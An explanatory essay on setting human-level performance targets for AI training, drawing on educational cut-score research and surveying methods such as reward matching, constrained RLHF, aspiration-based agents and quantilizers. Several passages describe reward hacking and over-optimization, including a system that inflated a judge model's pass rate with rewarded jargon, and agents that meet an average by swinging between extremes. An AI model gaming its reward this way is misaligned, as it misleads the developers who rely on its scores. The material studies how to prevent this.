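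A National Research Council committee reviewed all this in *Grading the Nation's Report Card* (1999) and called the process "fundamentally flawed" for three reasons. The results weren't believable, even to the board. They depended on the type and difficulty of the questions. Research also suggested that judges can't accurately estimate a borderline student's chance of answering a question correctly. The committee explained how small errors in these estimates can add up. If a borderline Advanced student has a 95% chance on each of 100 questions, judges who round this up to certainty will set the cut at 100 instead of 95.

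The committee still wanted NAEP to report by level, and admitted that nobody had a proven alternative method. In Hoff (1998), *Panel Assails Assessment Calculations*, Chester Finn, who had chaired the board when it began setting the levels, treated this as a victory because the critics had accepted both the levels and the role of judgement. In *The Status of Achievement Levels*, NCES, the government's education statistics centre, agreed to keep the levels on a trial basis and urged caution, but it and the board defended them as useful for following trends. The committee had accepted that a rising share of students above a fixed cut indicates progress even if the cut is too high. An AI developer can't use this defence, because the level itself is the training target.

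The next full evaluation, the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017), was less critical of the procedure. The committee found that the board had documented its 1992 work well, chosen a suitably broad set of judges and followed the professional standards of the time. But the documentation also showed that the results had the weaknesses critics had described. Judges' cuts varied considerably, later rounds didn't consistently bring them closer, and cuts still differed by question format and difficulty.

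The committee judged the levels' validity more favourably than the 1993 panel had. The share of students at Advanced was generally consistent with the share who did well on international tests and college-level exams. However, the published descriptions of the levels weren't the ones the judges had used to set the cut scores, because the board rewrote them afterwards. The committee also found little evidence on whether the levels suited the ways people used them, and noted that calling someone proficient in mathematics raises the obvious question of what they are proficient for.

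The consequences of a standard can also affect where people set it. A 2001 law threatened American schools with sanctions if too few students were proficient, but let each state define "proficient". Linn reports that the starting figures for eighth-grade mathematics ranged from 7% proficient in Arizona to 74.6% in North Carolina, although the two states had 21% and 30% proficient on NAEP. Colorado started counting "partially proficient" students as proficient. A company that earns more from a more capable system has a similar reason to prefer one panel's number to another's.

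### Tests that get easier or harder

Even a well-set cut score goes out of date when the test changes. Examiners replace questions every year so that candidates can't memorise them, and the new questions are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones. In *Similarity of the cut score in test sets with different item amounts*, the Hofstee cut for the Korean medical licensing exam rose from 61.9% in 2017 to 67.8% in 2018, while the Ebel cut barely changed. The Hofstee method uses candidates' scores, so the rise could be due to an easier exam or better candidates, and we can't tell which from the cuts alone.

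Examiners separate the two with anchor items, which are questions that appear in both versions. Suppose last year's paralegals averaged 70% on a test and 75% on its anchor items. This year's average 62% on the new version and 72% on the same anchors. The anchors haven't changed, so this year's group is about 3 points weaker. That leaves 5 of the 8 points to explain, and the new test must be about 5 points harder. A cut of 64% on the old version therefore becomes 59% on the new one. In general,

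new cut = old cut + (change in test average) − (change in anchor average)

This is the simplest form of equating, which converts scores on one version of a test into equivalent scores on another. It assumes that the anchors cover the same skills as the whole test, and that one point on them is worth one point on the test.

The Rasch model also adjusts the cut for task difficulty, but without assuming that every score shifts equally. In the earlier example with five tasks, an ability of 0.71 gave an expected score of 62%. If anchors show that the new tasks are all half a unit harder, the required ability stays at 0.71, but the expected score, and so the cut, falls to 54%.

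AI benchmarks often change without any such adjustment. Suppose a panel sets a target of 64% on a benchmark with 100 tasks, and the maintainers later delete 30 tasks that every model can solve. People at the target level get 90% of those 30 tasks right. They would therefore get 27 of the deleted tasks right and 37 of the remaining 70, so the equivalent target is now 53%. A developer who keeps training toward 64% is aiming 11 points above the human level the panel chose.

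The scorer can also change. A new version of one of Sunkavalli's model graders, for example, gave the same essays lower scores. The developer can use a fixed set of human work as the anchor, scoring it with the old and new graders to convert the target to the new grader's scale.

When two versions of a benchmark are equated, the anchor results should come from people. If the old tasks have leaked into a model's training data, the model may score 90% on the old version and 75% on the new one even though people find the two versions equally hard. Equating with the model's scores would then wrongly lower the target by 15 points.

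Equating keeps a cut score comparable from year to year, but it can't keep the score's meaning up to date. NAEP's mathematics and reading tests changed repeatedly after 1992 while most cut scores stayed in place, and the National Academies committee thought their meaning might have drifted. It still advised against setting new ones, mainly because that would break a 24-year record of trends. An AI developer without such a record has less reason to put off setting new cut scores.

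### Are all cut scores arbitrary?

Gene Glass's argument against cut scores, which Shepard and Linn both discuss, is based on the fact that ability is continuous. People just above and just below a cut are practically the same, so nothing in their performance marks the boundary. Each method of setting the cut depends on a choice that could have been made differently, such as what kind of candidate the judges imagine. The methods also produce conflicting cuts, and no further fact shows which is right. Glass concluded that examiners should either make standards less arbitrary or abandon them and interpret scores in other ways.

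James Popham replied in 1978 that a cut score is arbitrary in that somebody has to judge where it goes, but it needn't be thoughtless. Judges can record their reasons and compare the result with other evidence. Ronald Hambleton added that the contradictions between methods are predictable because the methods define competence differently. Shepard didn't accept this as a defence, because a school board that sees only the word "mastery" can't tell which definition applies.

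Glass's critics also argued that a flawed standard is better than none. Shepard agreed only where someone has to make the decision anyway and the benefits outweigh the harm from errors. A licensing board has to decide whether to license each person, whereas NAEP could have gone on publishing averages. Training is more like licensing because it has to stop somewhere, and a developer who sets no target is still choosing whatever level the system reaches.

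Part of Glass's objection matters less for training, because a system trained to 64% instead of 65% is only slightly different, while a candidate who falls one point short can lose a career. A 16-point gap between panels is still a serious problem.

The argument fails for targets that can be set by experiment. In 1972, James Block proposed requiring different levels of mastery from students and setting the cut score at the level that led to the best later results. Glass objected that more mastery nearly always helps, so the cut score would be 100% unless results rose and then fell as mastery increased. Shepard could hardly imagine a mental task where that would happen. But Gao and colleagues found this kind of curve for reward models, and the proxy-point method locates its peak by experiment. Judgement is unavoidable when the target is supposed to represent what people consider good enough,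 and Popham's reply is then only as strong as the reasons and checks behind the number.

### Checks to run before using a target

The cheapest check is a second panel, because it doesn't have to add judges. A developer with 12 experts can split them into two panels of six that have different leaders and never meet. If the Malaysian researchers had put all 12 specialists in one room, they would have got one number and probably a reassuringly small standard error.

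A second method is most useful when it relies on different evidence. In both the Angoff and Ebel methods, judges imagine a candidate, so both can be wrong for the same reason. Either would be better paired with a method in which judges sort real work. The developer should decide beforehand what to do if the methods disagree, or they will be tempted to pick the one with the more convenient result, as the landscape architects' committee did.

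The outside criterion should be something people already trust. The National Research Council committee mentions military enlistment standards, which depend on how likely recruits with each score are to complete their training. For a tenancy-review assistant, the developer could find paralegals who score near the target and ask their supervisors, without revealing the scores, whether the paralegals' work is good enough to send to clients. A "barely competent" target that most practising paralegals miss is also a warning sign. Shepard quotes examiners whose expert committees often set pass marks that would have failed more than half the candidates, even though the examiners believed nearly all of them were competent.

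The developer should then publish a range, along with the method, the judges' instructions and any later adjustments. The professional standards quoted in NCME's *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025) also call for an account of how judges may have influenced each other. With two panels, the standard error of their average is half the difference between them. The Malaysian panels average 57.6%, with a standard error of 8.3 points, compared with about 1 point from either panel alone. The 8.3-point estimate is rough because it rests on only two panels, but it changes the target. If overshooting is four times as bad as undershooting, the rule from the previous section now puts the target at about 51%.

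A developer can also test whether the range matters in practice. A system training toward 66% will usually reach 49% first, so the developer can save a copy at that point and show users work from both versions. If users find both acceptable, the panels' disagreement matters little in practice. If they don't, the developer can take both sets of work back to the judges and ask which one they had in mind.

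## Training a model to hit the target

To train a model toward a target, a developer has to express the target on the same scale as the reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rewards for language models into three kinds: scores from a learned reward model, checks against fixed rules (such as whether code passes its tests), and verdicts from another language model. A panel's pass mark of 64% carries over directly to pass/fail checks, where success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the target is an average reward of 0.64. With a learned reward model, the developer first has to use the model to score human work and find which reward corresponds to the level the panel chose.

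The developer then has to change the training objective, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes on raising the reward after the system reaches the target.

### Matching the score of human work

Rita and colleagues change the objective by comparing the model's answer with a demonstration for the same prompt. The reward model scores both, and the model in training receives

new reward = −(score of the model's answer − score of the demonstration)²

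If the demonstration scores 4, an answer that scores 3 gets a reward of −1, one that scores 6 gets −4, and only one that scores 4 gets the maximum of 0. The target is the demonstration's score, so it varies from prompt to prompt. Rita and colleagues call the method Reward Calibration from Demonstration.

They tested it on three tasks, using models with about 7 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained some models to maximize the reward, with and without a penalty for drifting from the original model, and others to copy the demonstrations word by word (supervised fine-tuning). A larger language model then judged the results by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person had written the text.

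In the first task, models continued Wikipedia articles. The reward was the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that an unchanged copy of the model assigned to the text. Human text averaged −1.95. The model trained to maximize this reward reached −0.19 by repeating the same sentences, and the judge took 1% of its texts for human. Reward matching reached −1.94, and the judge took 33% for human, up from 20% for the original model. But the judge took 73% of the real articles for human, so matching the human score closed only about a quarter of the gap. Making the original model's word choices slightly less random gave −1.96 and the same 33%, without any training.

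In the second task, models continued positive film reviews from their first ten tokens, and a classifier scored how positive the result was.

| Text | Average reward | Positive, according to the judge | Human, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| Original model | 1.10 | 73% | 68% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| Maximizing the reward | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
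| Maximizing, weak drift penalty | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| Maximizing, strong drift penalty | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| Reward matching | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

Reward matching avoided the collapse that came with plain maximization. However, the weak drift penalty gave the best results, at a reward well above the human score, so the human score was a safe place to stop but probably a little low. Matching had the advantage of giving a good result without a search for the right penalty.

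The third task was to summarize Reddit posts. The demonstrations were the summaries that annotators had preferred in pairwise comparisons. The paper describes these summaries as generated, so the "human" level here may partly be a model's. Reward matching gave an average preference score of 4.17, close to the demonstrations' 4.14, but its summaries averaged 138 tokens and the demonstrations only 40. Rita and colleagues then added a second reward for brevity and matched that too. The average length fell to 39 tokens, the preference score was 4.23, and the share of summaries judged verbose fell from 87% to 40%, about the same as for the demonstrations. Maximizing a weighted sum of the two rewards gave a preference score of 4.68 and an average length of 50 tokens, but only after a search for the best weight.

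Summaries did not always need a target. Plain maximization raised the preference score to 5.64, and the judge still classified 99% of the summaries as good and 98% as human. Rita and colleagues suggest this was because the reward model was better. They trust their judge mainly to detect extreme failures, so it could have missed smaller ones.

A panel's target could replace the demonstration's score in the formula, but a single number would not account for differences between prompts. If good summaries of a confusing post score 3 and good summaries of a simple one score 5, a target of 4 is too high for the first post and too low for the second. Rita and colleagues propose training a model to predict what a demonstration would have scored for prompts that lack one. A developer could train such a model on work a panel has accepted, which would give each prompt its own target.

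### Holding the reward at a chosen level

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used proxy points, the scores beyond which real quality falls, as their targets. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the real reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity in place of human ratings.

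Training on either reward alone raised quality at first and then lowered it. A surface fitted to the results, showing the quality expected at each pair of scores, peaked at a different pair from the two separate proxy points. Training toward the joint peak worked better. A developer who uses several rewards therefore shouldn't set each reward's target separately.

To hold a reward at its proxy point, Moskovitz and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier, which is a weight that changes during training:

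new weight = old weight + step size × (target − average reward)

While the average reward is below the target, the weight grows and training pushes the reward up harder. Above the target, the weight shrinks, and if it becomes negative, training pushes it down. If the weight can't go below zero, the target acts only as a floor, because training never pushes the reward down.

Both versions of the objective also keep the model as close as possible to the original, measured by KL divergence. For pass/fail tasks, the closest model that meets the target multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor, e^w, where w is the final weight (if the KL term has a weight of 1). Suppose the original model succeeds at an easy task 75% of the time and at an equally common hard one 25% of the time, for an average of 50%. To reach 70%, training has to triple the odds on both, from 3 to 9 and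 from 1/3 to 1. The model then succeeds 90% and 50% of the time, and w is ln 3, or about 1.1. The hard task stays harder than the easy one, which is good if the aim is to change the model as little as possible. A simulation of people might need separate targets for different tasks, because the tasks that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for the model.

If the original model is already above the target, the final weight is negative, so training rewards the model for getting things wrong. A developer probably doesn't want to teach a model to give wrong answers it could have avoided, so it seems safer to start from a weaker copy and train it up to the target.

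The target and floor versions produced the best text in the experiments, with the target version slightly ahead by the end. With the floor, the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain the difference. A version that maximized both rewards up to a cap did worse. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, because the objective both pushed the same rewards up and held them down. They also tried penalizing the squared distance from the proxy points, using fixed weights. This did worse than the target and floor versions, even though they chose the weights after ten trial runs.

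Setting the thresholds too low or too high reduced quality. When they were 10% too low, quality improved faster at first but levelled off lower, and when they were 10% too high, training went past the useful range. Of the pass marks set by the two Malaysian dental panels, the higher was a third above the lower. Percentages on such different scales aren't strictly comparable, but this suggests that typical disagreement between panels could easily be large enough to reduce quality.

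Multipliers also tend to overshoot and swing back. The usual theory guarantees that the average of all the models produced during training converges, but not that the final one does. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that averaging parameters this way is impractical for a large model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes an update rule meant to make the final model converge. Moskovitz and colleagues used simpler fixes, such as keeping the weights between −1 and 1.

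### Finding where the reward stops tracking quality

The proxy-point method needs several training runs and some access to a trusted measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the number of runs by adjusting the thresholds during a single run, checking quality at each pair of thresholds and moving toward the better ones. This saved a lot of computing, although one search stopped at a minor peak in quality instead of the highest one. They warn that the search may have started near a good answer, because there were only two rewards and the range of sensible thresholds was small.

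A fixed threshold may not be enough even when the developer measures it carefully. In 2025, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reimplemented the capped method with a 7-billion-parameter model and three sizes of reward model, and used a larger reward model to measure real quality. The cap kept the reward near its threshold, but real quality kept changing, so the same score evidently corresponded to different quality at different points in training.

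The study instead uses the model's text to detect when over-optimization begins. It trains the reward model to also predict which tokens are likely in the answers it learned from. When answers contained only tokens with some chance of appearing there, the reward model's preference between two answers matched the larger model's 75.9% of the time. For answers with unfamiliar tokens, the match rate fell to 58.1%, not much better than random guessing. The number of unfamiliar tokens rose sharply as over-optimization set in, so a developer could use it as a warning sign.

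The study's own method gives unfamiliar tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the other values unchanged. It reached higher real quality than the capped method and didn't need a performance target. It may well be the better tool if the only aim is to stop a model from exploiting a reward model, but it wouldn't help a developer who wants a system to perform like a fifth-grader.

Aouad and colleagues provide a limit on how much real quality can improve:

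gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence from the original model, M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model no longer raises the limit on quality. In experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation in quality. Because p is hard to measure, the formula is more useful for adjusting a known stopping point than for finding one. The tenfold increase in data extends the useful distance by about a fifth but raises the limit on quality by only about a tenth, because the limit grows with the square root of that distance.

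Another option is to repair the reward model during training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model and trained the language model again. Over-optimization tended to shrink with each round, but a little remained after the fourth. For most versions of the method, the gains were small after three rounds. Keeping all the old comparisons worked much better than using only the newest ones. Each retrained reward model is effectively a new version of the test, so the developer has to convert the performance target to the new scale every round.

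### Peaked rewards and acceptable behaviour

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a simpler formula for an agent that shouldn't collect too much reward:

utility = −|ω − total reward|

The utility peaks when the total equals ω and falls on either side. Their example is an agent that gathers resources and should leave some for others. They note that diminishing returns on reward wouldn't stop the agent from gathering more, because a little more would still be slightly better. They haven't tested the formula, but they suggest training one system that can aim for many values of ω and letting users choose after seeing the results. This would give users another way to compare work at different levels when panels disagree.

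Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, start from the psychologist Herbert Simon's idea that people often settle for acceptable results instead of looking for the best. A beginner who lands a spacecraft in a computer game may be happy not to have crashed, so copying the beginner's jerky flight would miss the point. Their learner aims for behaviour that the human would find acceptable, without being told what that is. For each kind of cost, such as distance from the landing pad, it pays

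penalty = max(0, α × (learner's cost − human's cost) + 1)

With α at 1, if the human lands 3 metres from the pad, a learner that lands equally far away gets a penalty of 1. The penalty is zero only if the learner lands within 2 metres. The method therefore sets a minimum target above the human level, despite its name. In the landing game, the learner scored 268 on average after training on simulated demonstrations that averaged 113. After training on flights by human players, the best version scored 193, compared with the players' 173.

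| Method | Rule | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Reward matching | Same score as the demonstration | Target |
| Multiplier with either sign | Exactly the chosen average | Target |
| Multiplier that can't go below zero | At least the chosen average | Floor |
| Maximizing with an upper limit | As much reward as possible up to the chosen average | Cap |
| Peaked utility | Exactly the chosen total | Target |
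| Focused satisficing | Better than the demonstration by a margin | Floor |

### What a squared penalty rewards

A squared penalty seems the obvious way to train toward a number, but it also penalizes variation. Let μ be the system's average score, σ² the variance of its scores and t the target. Each score's distance from the target is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the target. Squaring and averaging gives

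average of (score − t)² = (μ − t)² + σ²

because the cross term averages to zero. With a target of 70, a system that always scores 66 pays 16. One that averages exactly 70 with a standard deviation of 10 pays 100, so training favours the steady system that misses the target.

Consistent scores are usually welcome in a medical assistant, but they are a fault in a simulation of people. If fifth-graders average 70 with a standard deviation of 15, and the penalty is the squared distance from that average, a perfect simulation of them receives an average penalty of 225, while a system that simulates every pupil as scoring 60 receives only 100. Reward matching has a milder version of this problem. If a prompt has several demonstrations with different scores, the penalty is lowest when the model always scores their average, so the model will vary less than people do on that prompt.

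On pass/fail tasks, the penalty can miss the target entirely. With a target of 0.7, a success costs (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and a failure costs (0 − 0.7)², or 0.49. If the system succeeds with probability p, its average penalty is

0.09p + 0.49(1 − p) = 0.49 − 0.40p

With a target of 0.7, the average squared gap between each result and the target is 0.21 at a success rate of 70% and 0.09 at 100%, so training drives the success rate to 100%. With a target of 0.3, the penalties for success and failure are swapped, and training drives the success rate to zero. The absolute gap that Vamplew and colleagues use fails in the same way, because with a target of 0.7 the penalty is 0.3 for a success and 0.7 for a failure. They distinguish between applying a utility to each result and applying it to the average result. A target success rate needs the utility applied to the average.

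The developer should therefore compare the target with the average over a batch of attempts. Small batches still distort the result, because their averages vary by chance and the squared penalty counts this variation too. For a batch of n independent attempts, the penalty is lowest when the success rate is

p = (t − 1/(2n)) / (1 − 1/n)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With a target of 70%, it gives:

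| Attempts per batch | Success rate that training favours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% (from the calculation above) |
| 2 | 90% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 70.2% |

A developer can avoid this distortion by estimating the average success rate from earlier batches and giving each success a reward of 2 × (t − average), where t is the target rate. With a target of 70%, the reward for a success is 0.4 if the system has been succeeding 50% of the time, and −0.2 if it has been succeeding 80% of the time. The Lagrange multiplier also avoids the pass/fail problem because it works in much the same way, except that it adds up past gaps between the target and the average.

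A target for an average promises nothing about any single attempt, which is a bigger problem for agents that act over many steps.

### From a number to a band

A panel's cut score is uncertain, so it makes little sense to penalize a system for missing it by half a point. A developer could instead leave a band around the target without any penalty:

penalty = max(0, |average score − t| − w)²

Here w is half the width of the band. This is a proposal, and no published study appears to have tested it with a cut score. The width should be based on the standard error of the cut score, not the standard error of measurement.

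The medical school's ten teachers set a cut score of 69.1% with a standard error of 2.33 points. A band of one standard error on each side runs from 66.8% to 71.4%. The penalty is about 46 for a system that averages 60%, zero for one that averages 68%, and about 13 for one that averages 75%.

Inside the band, the other parts of the objective determine where the system ends up, and they will usually push it to an edge. If the only other aim is to stay close to a weaker original model, the system will stop near 66.8%. Stopping there has the same effect as lowering the target by one standard error, which amounts to assuming that overshooting is about five times as bad as undershooting. If another reward rises with the system's ability, the system will end up near 71.4%. A developer should choose the edges expecting the system to end up at one of them, and they needn't be equally far from the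 cut.

The developer also has to measure the system's average success rate with an error smaller than the band's width. At a success rate of 70%, the average of 100 attempts has a standard error of 4.6 points, about the full width of this band. Reducing the error to 1 point takes 2,100 attempts, so the developer would have to average over many batches. A very wide band would constrain the system too little. If the two Malaysian panels' marks formed its edges, the system could score anything from 49% to 66% without a penalty.

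*Certifiable Safe RLHF* already uses something like one side of such a band. It penalizes the model for harmful answers only when their expected cost exceeds a threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions two other ways to strengthen a limit on an average. One requires the model to meet the limit with high confidence, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs. A developer of simulated pupils could apply the second by training toward the spread of real scores as well as their average.

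### Bad work with a human-level score

The most serious limit of all these methods is that an answer can exploit the reward model and still get the same score as a person's answer. Suppose a reward model scores contract reviews for quality but adds a point for impressive jargon. A plain human review of quality 4 and a jargon-filled review of quality 3 would both score 4, so any penalty based on the score would be the same for both. The summaries that earned the same reward as the demonstrations, despite being more than three times as long, show that noticeably different work can get the same score in practice.

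Staying close to the original model doesn't rule out exploits. Wahi notes that an exploit can be present before training starts, or so close to the model's normal behaviour that a small change makes it common. In one system that revised its own instructions, a revision raised the pass rate on a judge model's check of its reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. If skilled people passed that check 80% of the time, the system would have met a human-level target.

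A target may even make such exploits harder to notice, because it removes the warning sign of an implausibly high reward that ordinary training can give. But a target does prevent exploits that push the score above the human level. These were most of the problem in the film-review experiment, since the judge classified 9% of the maximizing model's reviews as human-written, compared with 68% of the reward-matching model's.

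Adding targets can close particular loopholes, as the brevity reward did for summaries, but only those somebody has thought of. To look for others, a developer can pair the model's answers with human work that earned the same reward and ask people which they prefer, without saying which is which. If they consistently choose the human work, the reward model overrates the model's answers even at the target.

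## Agents that aim at a target over many steps

The methods in the previous section compare finished answers with a target. An agent that works in many steps has to aim at the target as it works, and what it should do next depends on what has already happened. For example, a program that plays a card game against beginners might be meant to average 70 points a match, like an ordinary club player. After an unlucky deal, it could play harder to make up the points or accept a lower score.

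### Passing the target along

SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that aim at a target over many steps. The user gives the agent an aspiration, which is a value or range that some quantity should reach. For example, the project would ask a climate-management AI to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering GDP, rather than to maximize some function of temperature and GDP.

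*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent can keep its aspiration within reach at every step. The agent first calculates the lowest and highest average total it could get from each situation. Suppose the card player can finish with 40 to 100 points after a good deal and 0 to 60 after a bad one, and the two are equally likely. Before the deal, its average total can therefore be anywhere from 20 to 80.

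The agent then finds where the target lies in the current range and keeps that relative position in the next one:

position = (target − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

new target = new lowest + position × (new highest − new lowest)

A target of 70 is five-sixths of the way from 20 to 80, so the new target is 90 after a good deal and 50 after a bad one, which average 70. An agent that kept a target of 70 after every deal would average only 65, because it can't get more than 60 with bad cards. It would also have to play as hard as possible after every bad deal.

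Each move also has a range of scores it can lead to. If the target lies inside that range, the agent can make the move. Suppose the target is 70, and one move leads to at most 60 points and the other to at least 80. The agent then picks each move half the time and aims for 60 or 80 afterwards. But to reach 60 after the first move, it has to maximize its score from then on. A developer can reduce this problem by calculating the ranges from two moderate strategies, such as those of a weak and a strong club player, instead of the worst and best possible play.

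The method guarantees that the average total meets the aspiration if the aspiration is feasible and the agent has a correct model of its world. There must also be a finite number of situations, and the agent must never return to an earlier one, because the calculation works backwards from the end. A card match satisfies these conditions, but most real work satisfies them only in a simplified model. An incorrect model shifts the average. For example, if good deals actually come up 40% of the time, the card player will average 66 points instead of 70.

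An aspiration can cover several quantities at once. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten apples or oranges in total for at most €1 each. The agent then needs one more reference strategy than there are quantities, so three for two quantities.

### Why a range is better than a point

A target range gives the agent more freedom to choose its moves. Suppose the card player prefers a move that leads to at least 80 points, and the alternative leads to at most 60. With a target of exactly 70, it can make the preferred move only half the time. With a range of 65 to 75, it can make it three quarters of the time, because 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75.

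This leaves no slack, since the agent must now average exactly 80 after one move and exactly 60 after the other. To keep a ten-point range for later, it can again make the preferred move only half the time. Dima and colleagues therefore include a setting for how quickly the range shrinks.

Without an upper limit, the agent would be a satisficer, which accepts any result above a threshold. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, discusses a common objection to satisficers. A satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work, because maximizing is a very effective way to clear a threshold. An upper limit weakens this incentive, since a maximizer would usually overshoot it.

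### Learning to hit an aspiration

The guarantee holds only if the agent already knows how its world works. An intern working with Heitzig tested whether an agent could learn to meet an aspiration without knowing this in advance. The experiments adapted Q-learning, a method in which the agent gradually estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring.

In the simplest version, the agent aimed at every step for a result a fixed fraction of the way from the worst action to the best. This worked in bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with different payouts. An agent that aimed 70% of the way up at each step ended with a total 70% of the way from the lowest possible to the highest.

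Aiming for a fixed fraction of the maximum at each step doesn't work when an action also changes what the agent can do next. Suppose an agent has to enter a room before it can collect up to 20 points there. If it aims for 70% at both steps, it enters the room 70% of the time and collects 14 points when it does, for an average of 9.8, or 49% of the maximum. Results in a simple boat-racing game also seemed to follow the square of the target fraction. A developer therefore can't tell in advance which fraction will give the right total.

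A second version passed the target along by relative position, as in the card game, but it was hard to train. An ordinary Q-learning agent only has to rank its actions correctly, while this one also needs accurate estimates of how much reward each will bring. Early in training, the estimates were too low and the target seemed hard to reach, so the agent chose the actions with the highest reward and overshot the target. Later in training, it compensated by avoiding reward near the end of each attempt. This moved its average reward toward the target, but the agent still maximized first and underperformed afterwards, which a developer who sets a target to prevent maximization would not want.

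Subtracting the points already earned from the target gave steadier results, because the agent could still correct an overshoot. Even an improved version did poorly at finding the exit of an empty room. Heitzig's group then turned to planning with a known model. Dima and colleagues mention later preliminary results suggesting that learning can work when there is only one quantity.

### An average can hide extremes

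An agent with a target average of 70 can meet it exactly by scoring 100 in 70% of matches and 0 in the other 30%. Its scores then have a standard deviation of 46 points, and it never plays like a club player. A target meant to stop the agent from exploiting a faulty reward would still let it exploit that reward fully in 70% of matches. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because an agent can meet any feasible target by maximizing in some matches and minimizing in the rest. Heitzig's group gives the example of an agent that has to restore the pre-industrial average temperature and randomizes between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

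Limiting the spread of the totals is only a partial solution. Suppose a match has ten hands worth 10 points each, and on each hand the agent has a 70% chance of taking all 10 points and otherwise deliberately scores zero. The standard deviation of its total is only 14.5 points, which could easily match the spread of human players, even though the agent scores either 0 or 10 on every hand.

Additional aspirations can help. Dima and colleagues point out that an aspiration can apply to whether an event happens, which lets the user limit the event's probability. A developer could ask for an average of 70 with at most a 5% chance of scoring below 50 and at most 5% of scoring above 90. The all-or-nothing player would break both limits. Another aspiration could limit the average number of hands the agent throws away. A panel could choose these limits much as judges in the Hofstee method choose acceptable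 failure rates.

### Choosing among acceptable actions

Even with tighter aspirations, an agent will often have several acceptable actions. Dima and colleagues suggest some criteria for choosing among them, including low variance in the final total. The quick way to apply this criterion is to prefer actions whose own target is close to the current one, while an exact calculation must also account for every later action.

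Another criterion is low "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. When each action has only one possible outcome, this equals the natural logarithm of the number of action sequences open to the agent. An assistant with two options at each of three steps has 8 possible sequences and a disordering potential of 2.1. If an administrator's password gave it 100 options at each step, it would have a million sequences and a potential of 13.8. An assistant held to this criterion would therefore tend to do the job without the password if it could.

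The agent can also prefer actions close to a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar tasks. This is probably the most useful criterion for a human-level target, because it makes the agent's methods, as well as its score, more like a person's.

Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimizing any of these measures, since that could bring back the problems of maximization. Instead, the agent combines them into a single penalty and chooses at random, with

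probability proportional to e^(−β × penalty)

With β at 1, an action with a penalty of 1 is 2.7 times as likely as one with a penalty of 2. The randomness may add some safety, because an action chosen at random from the adequate ones is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. The paper only proposes this approach and doesn't test whether the criteria reduce harm. Someone also has to decide how much weight each criterion gets.

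### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different kind of limit in 2015. Her agent, called a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action, such as how often people would take it. The agent ranks the actions by reward, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to its base probability. With q at 0.1, it picks from the best 10% of what people would do. With q at 1, it imitates people. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-reward action that anyone in the base would take.

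This puts a limit on harm, even harm that the reward doesn't measure. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q in the base, so it has to divide their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) can't exceed D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm from that action, and no harm is negative, then

expected harm = ΣQ(a)h(a) ≤ ΣD(a)h(a)/q

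The right-hand side is the base's expected harm divided by q. Suppose paralegals handle one dispute in 1,000 in a way that costs the client €100,000, for an average of €100 per dispute. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 would do this in at most one dispute in 100, for an average of up to €1,000. With q at 0.01, the limit rises to one in ten, for an average of up to €10,000. A maximizer would handle every dispute this way if doing so earned the highest reward.

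This works even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random pick is very likely safe. A performance target doesn't offer this protection, because harmful work can earn a human-level score.

A quantilizer, by contrast, doesn't aim at any particular level of performance. Its average score depends on both q and the base. The table assumes that human scores are normally distributed with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and that human work also does an average of 2 points of harm that the score doesn't capture.

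| Top share of human actions | Average score | Hidden harm at most | Score minus hidden harm at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 60.0 | 2 | 58.0 |
| 50% | 68.0 | 4 | 64.0 |
| 30% | 71.6 | 6.7 | 64.9 |
| 10% | 77.5 | 20 | 57.5 |
| 1% | 86.7 | 200 | −113 |

A developer who wanted an average score of 70 would have to set q at about 38% here. The required value would be different if human scores varied more or less. No value of q gives an average below the human average.

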